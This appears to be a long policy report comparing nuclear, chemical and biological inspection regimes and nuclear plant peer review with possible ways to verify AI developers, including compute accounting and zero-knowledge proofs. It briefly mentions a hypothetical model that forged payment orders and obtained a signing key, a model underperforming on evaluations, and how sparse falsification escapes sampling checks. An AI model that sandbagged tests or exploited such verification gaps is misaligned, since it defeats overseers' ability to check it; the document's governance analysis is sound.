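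Israel bombed a building in Syria's eastern desert in September 2007, and the United States waited until April 2008 to tell the agency and the public that it had been a nuclear reactor. By the time inspectors visited that June, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. The inspectors still found particles of processed uranium. Syria then refused further visits to the site, and the agency did not ask for a special inspection. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, and its Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

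The agency's improved handling of intelligence made no difference here, because the governments that knew about the building did not tell the agency until one of them had destroyed it. After North Korea, the agency may also have been wary of making another demand it could not enforce. It did establish the main fact, but doing so took four years and relied heavily on traces Syria had failed to remove.

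### Iran since June 2025

Few countries had as many inspections as Iran. According to Rauf, the agency carried out hundreds a year, taking more than 1,000 person-days. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had failed for years to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared places. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Alvira mentions reports that Israel timed its attack to follow the finding. If those reports are right, the finding helped to justify a war, even though it concerned old uranium traces and did not show that Iran was building a bomb.

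Before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, of which it had verified 432.9 kg. The total contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Rauf calculates that it would fit into 16 or more cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 centimetres across. If it were split equally among 16 cylinders, any two would hold more than a significant quantity. By the sampling formula, inspectors would have to test 11 of the 16 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of two fakes.

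The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Access to undamaged sites then partly recovered. By November 2025, inspectors had visited many of them, according to Grossi's statement to the Board (IAEA, 2025). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the inspections stopped. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in early June and again in September.

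A peace accord that summer did not open the bombed sites to inspectors. Grossi insisted that it gave his inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to let them in (Reuters, 2026). The inspectors had planned to start by checking whether their seals were intact and whether anything was missing.

In late 2026, IAEA inspectors still had no access to any of the attacked sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Bushehr was the only place they had inspected in the previous quarter. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, but the agency does not know exactly where it is. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the bombing started. The agency has since offered to examine the plant's design at an office in Tehran instead, but has not been able to do that either.

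Satellite images can't replace inspections. They have shown regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran stored highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying. Grossi has said he believes the uranium is still where it was in June 2025. The agency's formal position is more cautious: Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that, according to the November document, the agency can't conclude that there has been no diversion.

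Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argues that no rules exist for inspecting sites that have come under military attack, and that the IAEA has no right to inspect them until there are some. According to Nuclear Engineering International, he also says that the United States and Israel want the inspections so they can find out how much damage their bombs did. On 29 November he added that the agency can't demand inspections while it refuses to condemn the strikes (*Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, The Times of Israel, 2026). ABNA, a news agency that sides with Tehran, claims in *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting* that the United States has access to inspectors' information and could use it to choose new targets.

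The legal argument looks weak. Iran's safeguards agreement is still in force and requires prompt reports on the affected plants, and Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Eslami also says routine inspections continue as normal at undamaged sites, but the agency counted 13 undamaged facilities and has recently inspected only Bushehr.

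The fear of new strikes is harder to dismiss. In November 2025 the Board, which includes the United States, asked Grossi to report the locations of Iran's uranium as well as the quantities. An attacker could use a report proving that all the uranium was there to choose targets. This is an extreme form of the transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. An inspector who reported only that the stock was complete might ease it, if Iran trusted the inspector to reveal nothing else. But a government that had moved some of the uranium to a secret workshop would also have good reason to say it feared strikes.

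The IAEA Board voted on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The Board had put off this step three times since finding Iran in non-compliance, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto any Council action, so The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* describes concrete measures as unlikely.

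### What carries over to AI

Krawec examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI equivalent of each. She asked how technically difficult it would be, whether it needs international cooperation, who would want it, and how soon it could start. She discusses three tools in detail:

| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility, according to Krawec |
|---|---|---|
| Database of news, research papers, trade announcements and other open sources | A public database on AI models, companies and chip shipments | High, because nobody's consent is needed |
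| Voluntary reports beyond what a state must declare | Extra reports on computing power, misuse and outside audits | Medium, because it depends on companies' goodwill |
| Physical inventory listing | A confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low, because no authority can demand it |

These ratings measure how easy each tool would be to set up, and the easier tools would generally prove less. An inspector could check a list of chips against the chips in the building, whereas Larkfield's inspectors would have learned little more from a public database than from the newspapers. But Krawec's general recommendation, to compare open sources, voluntary reports and inspectors' own measurements, fits the IAEA's history well. For example, an Iranian exile group publicly named the secret enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, and inspectors went there the following year.

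Nuclear safeguards methods carry over better to AI hardware than to software. Material accounting would miss the theft of a model's weights. If a thief copies Larkfield's only set, Larkfield still has one set at the end of the year, so the amount unaccounted for is zero. Inspectors also can't weigh a capability, and the amount of computing used to produce it becomes a less reliable measure over time. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in twenty years as it is today, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing.

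| IAEA method | Chips and data centres | Weights and capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | Chips bought should equal chips in use, sold or scrapped | Copying a file leaves the books balanced |
| Significant quantity | A number of chips or operations, which would need regular revision | No fixed amount |
| Random sampling | Works if cheating takes many chips | Fails if one hidden copy is enough |
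| Seals and cameras | Could show that nobody has moved or rewired a machine | Can't rule out copying over a network |
| Environmental sampling | Heat and power use show roughly how busy a data centre is | No known equivalent |
| Special inspection | Possible, given a legal right of entry | Possible, if the records have survived |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that layers of inspection, cameras, sampling, satellite images and accounting make nuclear violations detectable in practice, and that a similar system could watch over computing power. The nuclear record partly supports this. Since 1991 the agency has repeatedly found that declarations were false or incomplete, usually with outside help. It has also spent decades inspecting plants whose owners feared losing trade secrets. Two of its methods, reading documents on the host's premises and treating a secret process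 as a closed box, would also work in an AI company. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) expects that AI agreements will have to balance privacy against intrusive checks such as access to code and data centres.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* makes the opposing case. IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but AI capabilities offer nothing equivalent to count. The paper adds that a nuclear inspector doesn't have to be as capable as the people who run the plant, whereas someone checking an AI system's capabilities does. The second claim is too strong, because AISI measured how well Claude Mythos Preview could attack a network even though it couldn't have built such a model itself. Still, its test showed only the minimum the model could do. Unlike the weight of plutonium, a model's score depends on the instructions, tools and time that the tester gives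 it, and perhaps on whether the model tries.

Even with perfect instruments, inspectors would still need consent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the IAEA works with the consent of states and can't enforce its own rules, and that an AI agency would face the same limits. North Korea, Syria and Iran all shut inspectors out when the questions became most important. A company might find it harder than a state does to refuse inspectors, because a court can order it to admit them, but only in a country whose government wants the inspection.

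Inspectors of AI developers would also have less time to act. A state would need at least a week or so to make a weapon from missing plutonium, but someone who copies an AI model's weights and has the chips to run them can use the model the same day.

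## Inspections after chemical, biological and reactor incidents

North Korea and Syria turned IAEA inspectors away and faced few consequences at the time. In principle, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons, have given up the right to refuse its inspectors. The treaty had 193 members at the end of 2025, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

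### A right that nobody has used

Most OPCW inspections are routine visits to sites that members have declared. A *challenge inspection* can take place anywhere on a member's territory, and any other member can demand one. The rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and in a technical annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. They work like this:

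1. The accusing state names a site and explains its suspicion to the OPCW's director-general and its Executive Council, which has 41 member states.
2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. To do so, three-quarters of all its members must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.
3. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands.
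4. The host must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of landing, and let it in within 108.
5. The inspection lasts at most 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more.

Five days can therefore pass between the notice and the first look inside. To stop the host from emptying the site in the meantime, the rules require it to start recording, within 12 hours of the team's landing, every vehicle that leaves. Inspectors then watch the exits and may check what vehicles are carrying, but they may not search private cars or people leaving on foot. That limit makes sense at a chemical plant, where the evidence is mostly tanks and drums, but at Larkfield an employee could walk out with the model's weights in a pocket or delete the logs from a desk.

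Once inspectors are inside, the host has a right to managed access, as in nuclear safeguards. In exceptional cases it can admit only individual inspectors to a sensitive area. It can also limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present, so that the inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes. The final report describes how well the host cooperated.

Britain held practice challenge inspections at its own government sites. At a workshop reported in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), a Foreign Office official said Britain had learned that no building was too sensitive for some form of access, but that hosts who seemed too helpful made the inspectors suspicious. Because these were friendly exercises, they are better evidence that a host can protect its secrets than that inspectors can detect cheating.

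The final report goes to every member state, but the detailed evidence stays with the OPCW's staff. The host sees a draft and can ask the staff to remove confidential information that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the public gets only general information unless the host consents to more. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and they can keep the most sensitive plans and photographs locked up at the inspected site. The OPCW isn't liable if an inspector leaks something.

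This protection has one large gap, because the accusing state may ask to send an observer. The host can refuse, but the report will record the refusal. The team must keep the observer informed of its findings, and the observer can talk to their own embassy throughout. A company worried about a rival government would probably object more to the observer than to the inspectors.

Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, found that no member had requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first quarter-century. The later investigations in Syria and Ukraine have used other procedures. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States, but neither accuser had asked for an inspection.

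Tucker mentions three obstacles to requesting an inspection: politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and the fear that the accused will demand an inspection in return. As Carnegie and Carson would expect, protecting sources is difficult because the request must include the information behind the suspicion. An inspection might also find nothing. Tucker thinks inspectors are more likely to find a pattern of discrepancies than a "smoking gun", and a cheating state could present an inconclusive report as an acquittal. Bertha adds that the longer states wait, the more attention the first inspection will attract and the more damage a failure would do.

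The threat of a challenge inspection may keep states compliant, because any member state can demand one, but it did not make Syria honest about its chemical weapons.

### Naming the attacker in Syria

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburbs of Ghouta and under threat of American air strikes. According to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*, it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, all of which were later destroyed. By 2014 there were reports of new attacks and doubts about the declaration.

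Other members could have demanded a challenge inspection, but they never did. They also didn't use a stronger power, which dated from 2013, when the Council told the OPCW to inspect any site that a member linked to the Syrian programme, with no vote to stop it. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, thinks that they feared the political risks, and that a failed investigation could have damaged the mechanisms. Instead, the director-general set up one team to establish whether attacks had taken place and another to check the declaration, both by agreement with the Syrian government. This got inspectors into Syria, but Trapp points out that the members had never negotiated the teams' terms of reference, which made it easier to accuse the teams of bias.

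In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded a challenge inspection after the attack on Douma in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria a week later. An inspection would have given them facts about the targets, one of which he considers a questionable choice. But it might not have found much, given the notice period and days of negotiation at the gate.

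The first investigators in Syria could say whether somebody had used chemical weapons but not who. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint UN–OPCW body to identify the attackers, and the following year it blamed Syrian government forces for some of the attacks. Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted to give the job to the OPCW itself. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes how, in 2020, OPCW staff formally held a member responsible for using chemical weapons for the first time. By January 2026 they had published five reports on seven cases, blaming the government in most of them and Islamic State in one.

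These reports are public, although they withhold witnesses' names. Anyone can check the reasoning, which is an advantage over a challenge inspection. But publication had little visible effect on the Syrian government. Investigators blamed it for further attacks in 2017 and 2018, after the first public findings against it. In 2021 the members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, but the government still didn't correct its declaration.

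Trapp describes how the OPCW's Council, which had mostly worked by consensus, split once investigators began to assign blame. The accusation probably did more damage than its publication, because Russia sat on the Council and would have seen a confidential report too.

Secrecy also did some damage. In 2019 somebody leaked an internal paper by an OPCW inspector who doubted that aircraft had dropped the gas cylinders in Douma, though the published report implied they had. Russia and Syria presented the paper as proof of a cover-up. An OPCW inquiry later found that two former inspectors had broken their duty of confidentiality, and in 2023 the OPCW's investigators concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinders. If the original report had discussed and answered the inspector's doubts, the leak would have been less useful to Russia and Syria.

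Cooperation started only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports that within a year OPCW teams had made eight trips to 23 places, and that over 100 sites besides the 26 declared ones may have been involved. Some leads came from the old government's chemical weapons experts, who pointed out undeclared items at one location in August 2025. The visit there was delayed (OPCW, 2026). *UN hails major breakthrough in efforts to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons legacy* (Guldogan, 2026) reports that inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions in May 2026. Syria has since regained its rights, but 19 of the 26 questions about its original declaration remain open.

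Ukraine is trying a different arrangement. In November 2026, it published its own investigation of Russia's use of riot-control agents. Britain's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero says in its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* that OPCW staff confirmed the method met their standards. Britain now wants the OPCW to identify those responsible. Both Russia and Ukraine deny using chemical weapons. A neutral body's approval of a method is weaker than its own finding, but it requires less access.

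### Sverdlovsk and the exchange of visits

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly kept a large weapons programme. In April 1979 people who lived or worked near Compound 19, a military microbiology site in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), began to die of anthrax. The KGB took away hospital records, and when the United States asked about the outbreak in 1980, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured American cities giving the same explanation. Some American experts, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible.

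President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, said in 1992 that the military had caused it. Meselson then led a team of outside scientists to the city. Two local pathologists had hidden notes and tissue samples from the KGB, and the team also obtained an official list of the dead. The team mapped the victims' movements by asking relatives where each victim had been.

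Most of the victims had been in a narrow strip that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Weather records showed that the wind had blown along this strip on 2 April. Further along the same line, farm animals had died in villages up to 50 kilometres away. In 1994 Meselson's team published these findings in *Science*, concluding that an escape from the military site had caused the outbreak and that at least 66 people had died.

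Outsiders established the main fact without entering Compound 19, but it took them fifteen years and a change of government, and they could not say what had gone wrong inside.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. The American and British governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private, partly to avoid weakening him. In January 1991 their experts secretly visited four Soviet institutes, and in December a Soviet team visited four American sites.

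One of the Soviet visitors was Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the programme. He later wrote that he and his colleagues had justified their work by assuming the Americans were lying about having ended their own programme in 1969. He found neglected buildings and civilian research, and stopped believing that the American programme still existed. His superiors wanted a report saying that it did, and he resigned and soon left for the United States. This is one defector's memoir, but it bears directly on whether inspection can slow a race, because the visit removed Alibek's reason for racing but did not change his superiors' minds.

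In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on more visits. Each country could visit the others' non-military sites as long as it respected commercial secrets, and reciprocal visits to military sites would follow. American and British teams went to Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams went to Western sites, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer.

Reciprocal visits did not suit the problem, because the Western governments wanted Russia to explain a programme that had existed, while Russia insisted on treating all three countries as equally suspect. An American drug company therefore had to open its plants to settle a question about Russian laboratories, and the Russian visitors claimed to have found suspicious things there too. The three governments never agreed on how to visit military sites, and the visits stopped with Compound 19 still closed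 to the inspectors. David Kelly, a British inspector who took part, blamed the failure mainly on Russia's refusal to account for the old programme.

Confidentiality let Gorbachev and Yeltsin admit things quietly, and it probably got the first visits started. It also meant that when Russia stopped cooperating, nobody outside the three governments knew enough to press it. The visits may also have made later inspections harder. American drug companies opposed intrusive checks, and in 2001 the United States rejected a verification scheme for the treaty. *Governing dual-use technologies* attributes the rejection to concern about proprietary information.

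### Private ratings for nuclear plants

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 convinced American nuclear companies that the worst operator could put all of them out of business. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Every company with a nuclear plant joined.

INPO sends a team of about twenty people to each plant roughly every two years. Some are INPO staff and others work at other companies' plants. For about two weeks they watch operators and maintenance crews, look at equipment, and compare what they see with INPO's standards. They discuss their findings with the company's chief executive, and INPO gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5. Later teams check whether the company has fixed the problems the earlier team found.

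The report is confidential. The usual argument for confidentiality is that people speak more freely if their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and a federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument in 1992. INPO had voluntarily given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports on the causes of incidents at plants, on condition that the NRC did not publish them. A public-interest group sued for the reports under the Freedom of Information Act and lost.

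Yet some people do see the ratings. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO based largely on interviews, the political scientist Joseph Rees describes a closed annual meeting where chief executives learn how every plant was rated. A low rating is embarrassing in front of that audience. The other executives also have good reason to press whoever got it to improve, because if a reactor has a serious accident, the law requires the owners of all the others to help pay for the damage. Their jointly owned insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. NRC inspectors are stationed at each plant and can read the reports there.

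Rees thinks peer pressure works but depends on the NRC in the background. His best example is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant privately for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the company that its management was at fault, and in 1988 the two top executives left. After that, INPO was more willing to take its complaints to a company's board.

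American plants did improve a great deal. In 1980 the average reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year, and by 2000 less than once. Government figures also show how much of their maximum possible output the plants produced:

| Year | Share of maximum output |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 56% |
| 1990 | 66% |
| 1998 | 78% |
| 2000 | 88% |

Output is only a rough guide to safety, though a plant that keeps breaking down can't produce much. It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from INPO, because every company joined, leaving no outsiders to compare with, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and mergers raised the output of the affected plants by about 10 per cent. But companies began selling their plants to competitive operators only in 1999, so these changes can't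 explain most of the earlier gains.

INPO's critics say that private reports protect weak operators. People living near Peach Bottom could not read INPO's years of criticism of the plant before it was shut down. In 1993 the campaign group Public Citizen compared leaked INPO reports with the NRC's published assessments and said that many problems INPO had reported were missing from the assessments. Both INPO and the NRC also missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor's lid.

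The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which companies founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, extended peer review to the rest of the world in a weaker form. Reviews were voluntary at first, only the operator received the findings, and some countries had weak regulators. Tokyo Electric, which ran the Fukushima plant, was a member. In 2002 it admitted to falsifying safety records for years, which came out because a contractor's employee had told the Japanese government. A parliamentary inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima meltdowns found that the regulator had been too close to the industry to control it. After the meltdowns, WANO's members agreed to reviews at least every four years, added emergency planning to them, and later introduced ratings.

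### When private findings changed behaviour

| Inspection | Who saw the findings | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | All member states, with the details kept back | Nobody has requested one |
| Syrian attacks | Everybody | Suspended rights, but no real cooperation until the government fell |
| Meselson's team at Sverdlovsk | Everybody | General agreement on the cause |
| US–UK–Russian visits | Three governments | Some admissions, then deadlock over military sites |
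| INPO | The operator, other chief executives, the insurer and the regulator | Large improvements, partly from other causes |
| WANO before 2011 | The operator | Varied by country |

INPO's findings were private, but they reached people who could punish the operator. The operator's chief executive faced colleagues, an insurer and a regulator who all knew the rating. At first, WANO reported only to the operator, which could ignore the report. The American and British governments knew the findings from the Russian sites, but they had no penalty they were willing to use. AI evaluators who may report only to the company they examined are in roughly WANO's original position, unless somebody with power over the company can also read the report.

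How much confidentiality helped also depended on what inspectors asked. A plant manager could accept INPO's criticism and fix the problem without admitting to a crime. Syria and Russia would have had to confess to breaking a treaty, and keeping the findings private did little to make that easier. Larkfield's inspectors might therefore get better answers in private to "how did the model get the signing key?" than to "did you lie about containing it?".

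Most American power companies in the 1980s also sold electricity in separate territories, so, unlike AI companies, they didn't compete with each other for customers. They could show a neighbour how they ran a plant without losing business, and an accident at one company harmed the others too. A closed meeting of AI chief executives would keep Larkfield's rating from the public but reveal it to the rivals most likely to race.

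## Experiments in proving a fact without revealing the secret

INPO's inspectors saw almost everything at a plant and kept it to themselves, which worked because the companies trusted them to. Some physicists and computer scientists have tried to make that trust unnecessary by looking for ways to convince an inspector that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so that even a dishonest inspector has no secrets to pass on. They first worked on inspecting nuclear warheads, and others now propose similar methods for AI.

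### A box with two lights

Treaties between the United States and Russia have limited deployed nuclear weapons, and inspectors could check those limits by counting silos, submarines and bombers. A treaty that also covered warheads in storage would need a way to confirm that a closed container holds a warhead. A radiation detector could do this, but its readings would also reveal the warhead's design.

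An *information barrier* is a box that takes the readings, analyses them, and shows only a result, such as a green or red light. The host has to be sure that the box can't pass on anything secret, and the inspector has to be sure that nobody has rigged it to show green. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, points out that the host usually keeps the box before an inspection and so has a chance to tamper with it. A more complicated box is harder for either side to check.

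Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a system to confirm agreed attributes of an object: that it contained plutonium, that the plutonium had at least a minimum mass, and that its mix of isotopes was within certain limits. But a host who knows the minimum also knows how much plutonium it can remove and still pass. The alternative is to compare the object with a *template*, a measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. That would detect many more kinds of cheating, but the template is itself a secret.

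Britain and Norway practised the whole process. Hoibraten (2011) describes their project as the first collaboration on verifying warhead dismantlement between a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons. The NPT forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons, so Norwegian inspectors could not lawfully learn a British warhead design. According to the UK government, the two teams negotiated the scope of the inspection in December 2008, and in June 2009 the inspectors monitored the dismantlement of one imaginary warhead. Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspector, so a mistake would not have exposed real secrets. The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative (2010) report is mostly about this exercise.

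The two countries also developed an information barrier together. By 2015 the United Kingdom-Norway Initiative was treating "confidence in verification processes" as a research area of its own. The exercise was a good test of whether two teams could agree on procedures, but it showed little about whether the equipment would withstand a host with a real secret and a reason to cheat, because this host had neither. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) say in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* that information barriers both sides can trust have proved difficult to build.

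### Why a matching warhead leaves a blank

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to avoid recording the secret at all. Their 2012 paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles into both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that she was honest. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets. If Bob counts 419 marbles in each, he knows that the bags matched, but he can't tell whether each bag held 7 marbles or 70.

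*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), their paper in *Nature*, replaces the marbles with neutrons and the buckets with tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of liquid. When a fast neutron hits a droplet, the droplet can turn into a visible bubble, which stays there. The tube therefore keeps count without any electronics. The method works like this:

1. The two sides agree on a number, *N*, which is how many bubbles each tube would collect from the neutron source if nothing stood in the way.
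2. The host privately works out how many bubbles each tube would collect with a warhead in the way. It then exposes each tube to neutrons in advance, to make up the difference.
3. The host brings out several sets of preloaded tubes, the objects for inspection, and a *reference object* that both sides accept as a real warhead. The inspector decides at random which set to use with which object.
4. They expose every object to the neutron source and count the bubbles.

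Suppose *N* is 1,200. The host preloads 800 bubbles in a tube behind a thick part of the warhead, where enough neutrons get through to make 400 more, and 300 in a tube behind a thin part, where enough get through to make 900 more. Both tubes end at about 1,200, like every other tube, so the picture is blank. The counts still vary at random by about √1,200, or 35, but the inspector could have predicted that before arriving. If a dummy lets through enough neutrons for 550 bubbles at the thick part, that tube ends at 1,350, which is too far from 1,200 to be chance. *A Zero Knowledge Protocol For Nuclear Warhead Verification*, the laboratory version of the paper, describes the advantage over an information barrier: the sensitive information is never measured, so nobody has to hide it.

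The inspector chooses at random so that the host can't preload a set of tubes to suit a dummy. With one real warhead and one dummy, the host has an even chance that the inspector will pair each set with the object it was made for. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 95 per cent after five rounds. With nine dummies and one real reference, the host gets the pairing it needs only one time in ten. If the measurement also misses one mismatch in ten, the host's chance of escaping detection in a given round is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

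### The test with metal cubes

Philippe and colleagues tested the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, using two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium in place of a warhead. They hid the cubes under an aluminium hood and placed a row of seven preloaded tubes behind them. Each exposure took about four minutes and was meant to leave about 120 bubbles in a tube. They repeated each test ten times and added up the results, giving an *N* of 1,191.

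The experiment used one matching object and four dummies. The table gives the probability that a matching object would, by chance, produce a deviation at least as large as the one observed.

| Object under the hood | Probability |
|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 0.47 |
| Pattern swapped left to right | Less than 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added or removed | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ or less |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 0.013 |

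The test clearly exposed the first three dummies. The fourth would fail if the two sides had agreed to reject anything below 0.05, but so would one genuine object in twenty. At a threshold of 0.01, it would pass. Philippe and colleagues recommend repeating the test or counting more bubbles. Their experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it demonstrated the principle but not how well the method would work on a warhead.

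A failed test reveals information about the object being inspected. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a 2015 critique by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, notes that even an honest host can fail. If the object is slightly out of position, its edges show up in the picture. If the neutron source never switches on, the inspector sees the preload itself, which is a negative of the warhead. Errors too small to see in one test could add up over many. The risk of exposing its own secrets this way also deters a host from cheating.

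The larger problem is getting a reference object that is known to be real. The method shows only that the objects are alike, and Marleau and colleagues point out that they could all be empty containers. Somebody has to establish by other means that one of them is a real warhead, and then keep it under watch between inspections, because every later test needs it. Princeton University (2016) listed how to obtain and confirm this warhead among the open questions. It also described a proposal to measure many warheads, including some that the inspector picks from deployed missiles. At least some of those are presumably real, so if all the objects match, all of them are real.

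Later experiments improved other parts of the method. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* describes tubes that the inspector makes and can later recognise by how they scatter laser light, so the host can't swap them. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports a test that hides the object's composition behind a filter of unknown thickness, but this test also compares the object with a genuine reference. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* describes the search for the best protocol as unfinished after decades of research.

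### Cryptographic proofs about AI

Larkfield could make claims about how much computing power went into its model, which code and data went into it, and what the model can do. To check any of these claims, the inspectors also need to know that they are examining the model that forged the payment orders, which is the reference problem again. A hash of the weights, lodged with a third party before the incident, would serve as the reference, as the genuine warhead does in warhead inspections.

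A mathematical *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing more. Here is a simplified version of an example that Marleau and colleagues use. Alice says that she knows a number whose square leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. (It is 10, because 100 = 77 + 23.)

1. Alice picks a random number, say 6, and sends Bob its square, 36.
2. Bob asks either for the random number or for the random number multiplied by the secret one.
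3. If he asks for the first, she sends 6, and he checks that 6² is 36. If he asks for the second, she sends 60, and he checks that 60² leaves the same remainder as 36 × 23. Both leave 58.

Somebody who doesn't know the secret can prepare for either request but not both, and so gets caught half the time. The chance of surviving 20 rounds is about one in a million. Bob sees either a random number or a secret that a random number has scrambled, so he learns nothing about the secret itself. (With a number as small as 77 he could find the secret by trying every possibility. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits.)

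Running an AI model is a very long series of additions and multiplications, and cryptographers can prove that those were done correctly too. Larkfield could commit to a set of weights, much as it would lodge a hash, and then prove that those weights turn a given input into a given output. It could also prove that a given training procedure produced the weights. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) lists existing proofs of both kinds, as well as systems that audit a private model and its training data for agreed properties. The checker normally has to know the model's general design but doesn't see the weights.

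The difficulty is that these proofs are slow to produce. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, a calculation that normally takes seconds at most. Proving training is much slower. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image classifier with 10 million weights, although the checker could verify the proof in a fraction of a second. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and the largest language models have many thousands of times as many weights. These proofs could settle a dispute about a few of a model's outputs, but for now they can't cover the training of a leading model.

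### Running part of the training again

Shavit's design uses a check that needs less computation. If a developer has kept its checkpoints, an inspector can pick two neighbouring ones at random, load the first, repeat the logged training steps and see whether the result matches the second. A match is good evidence that the developer used the code and data in its log for that stretch of training.

The sampling works as it does for cans of plutonium, and has the same weakness. If a log has 10,000 stretches and the developer has falsified 100 of them, repeating 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one, and takes 3 per cent of the original run's computing. If the developer has falsified only one, the chance falls to 3 per cent, and Larkfield might want to hide only one doctored batch of data.

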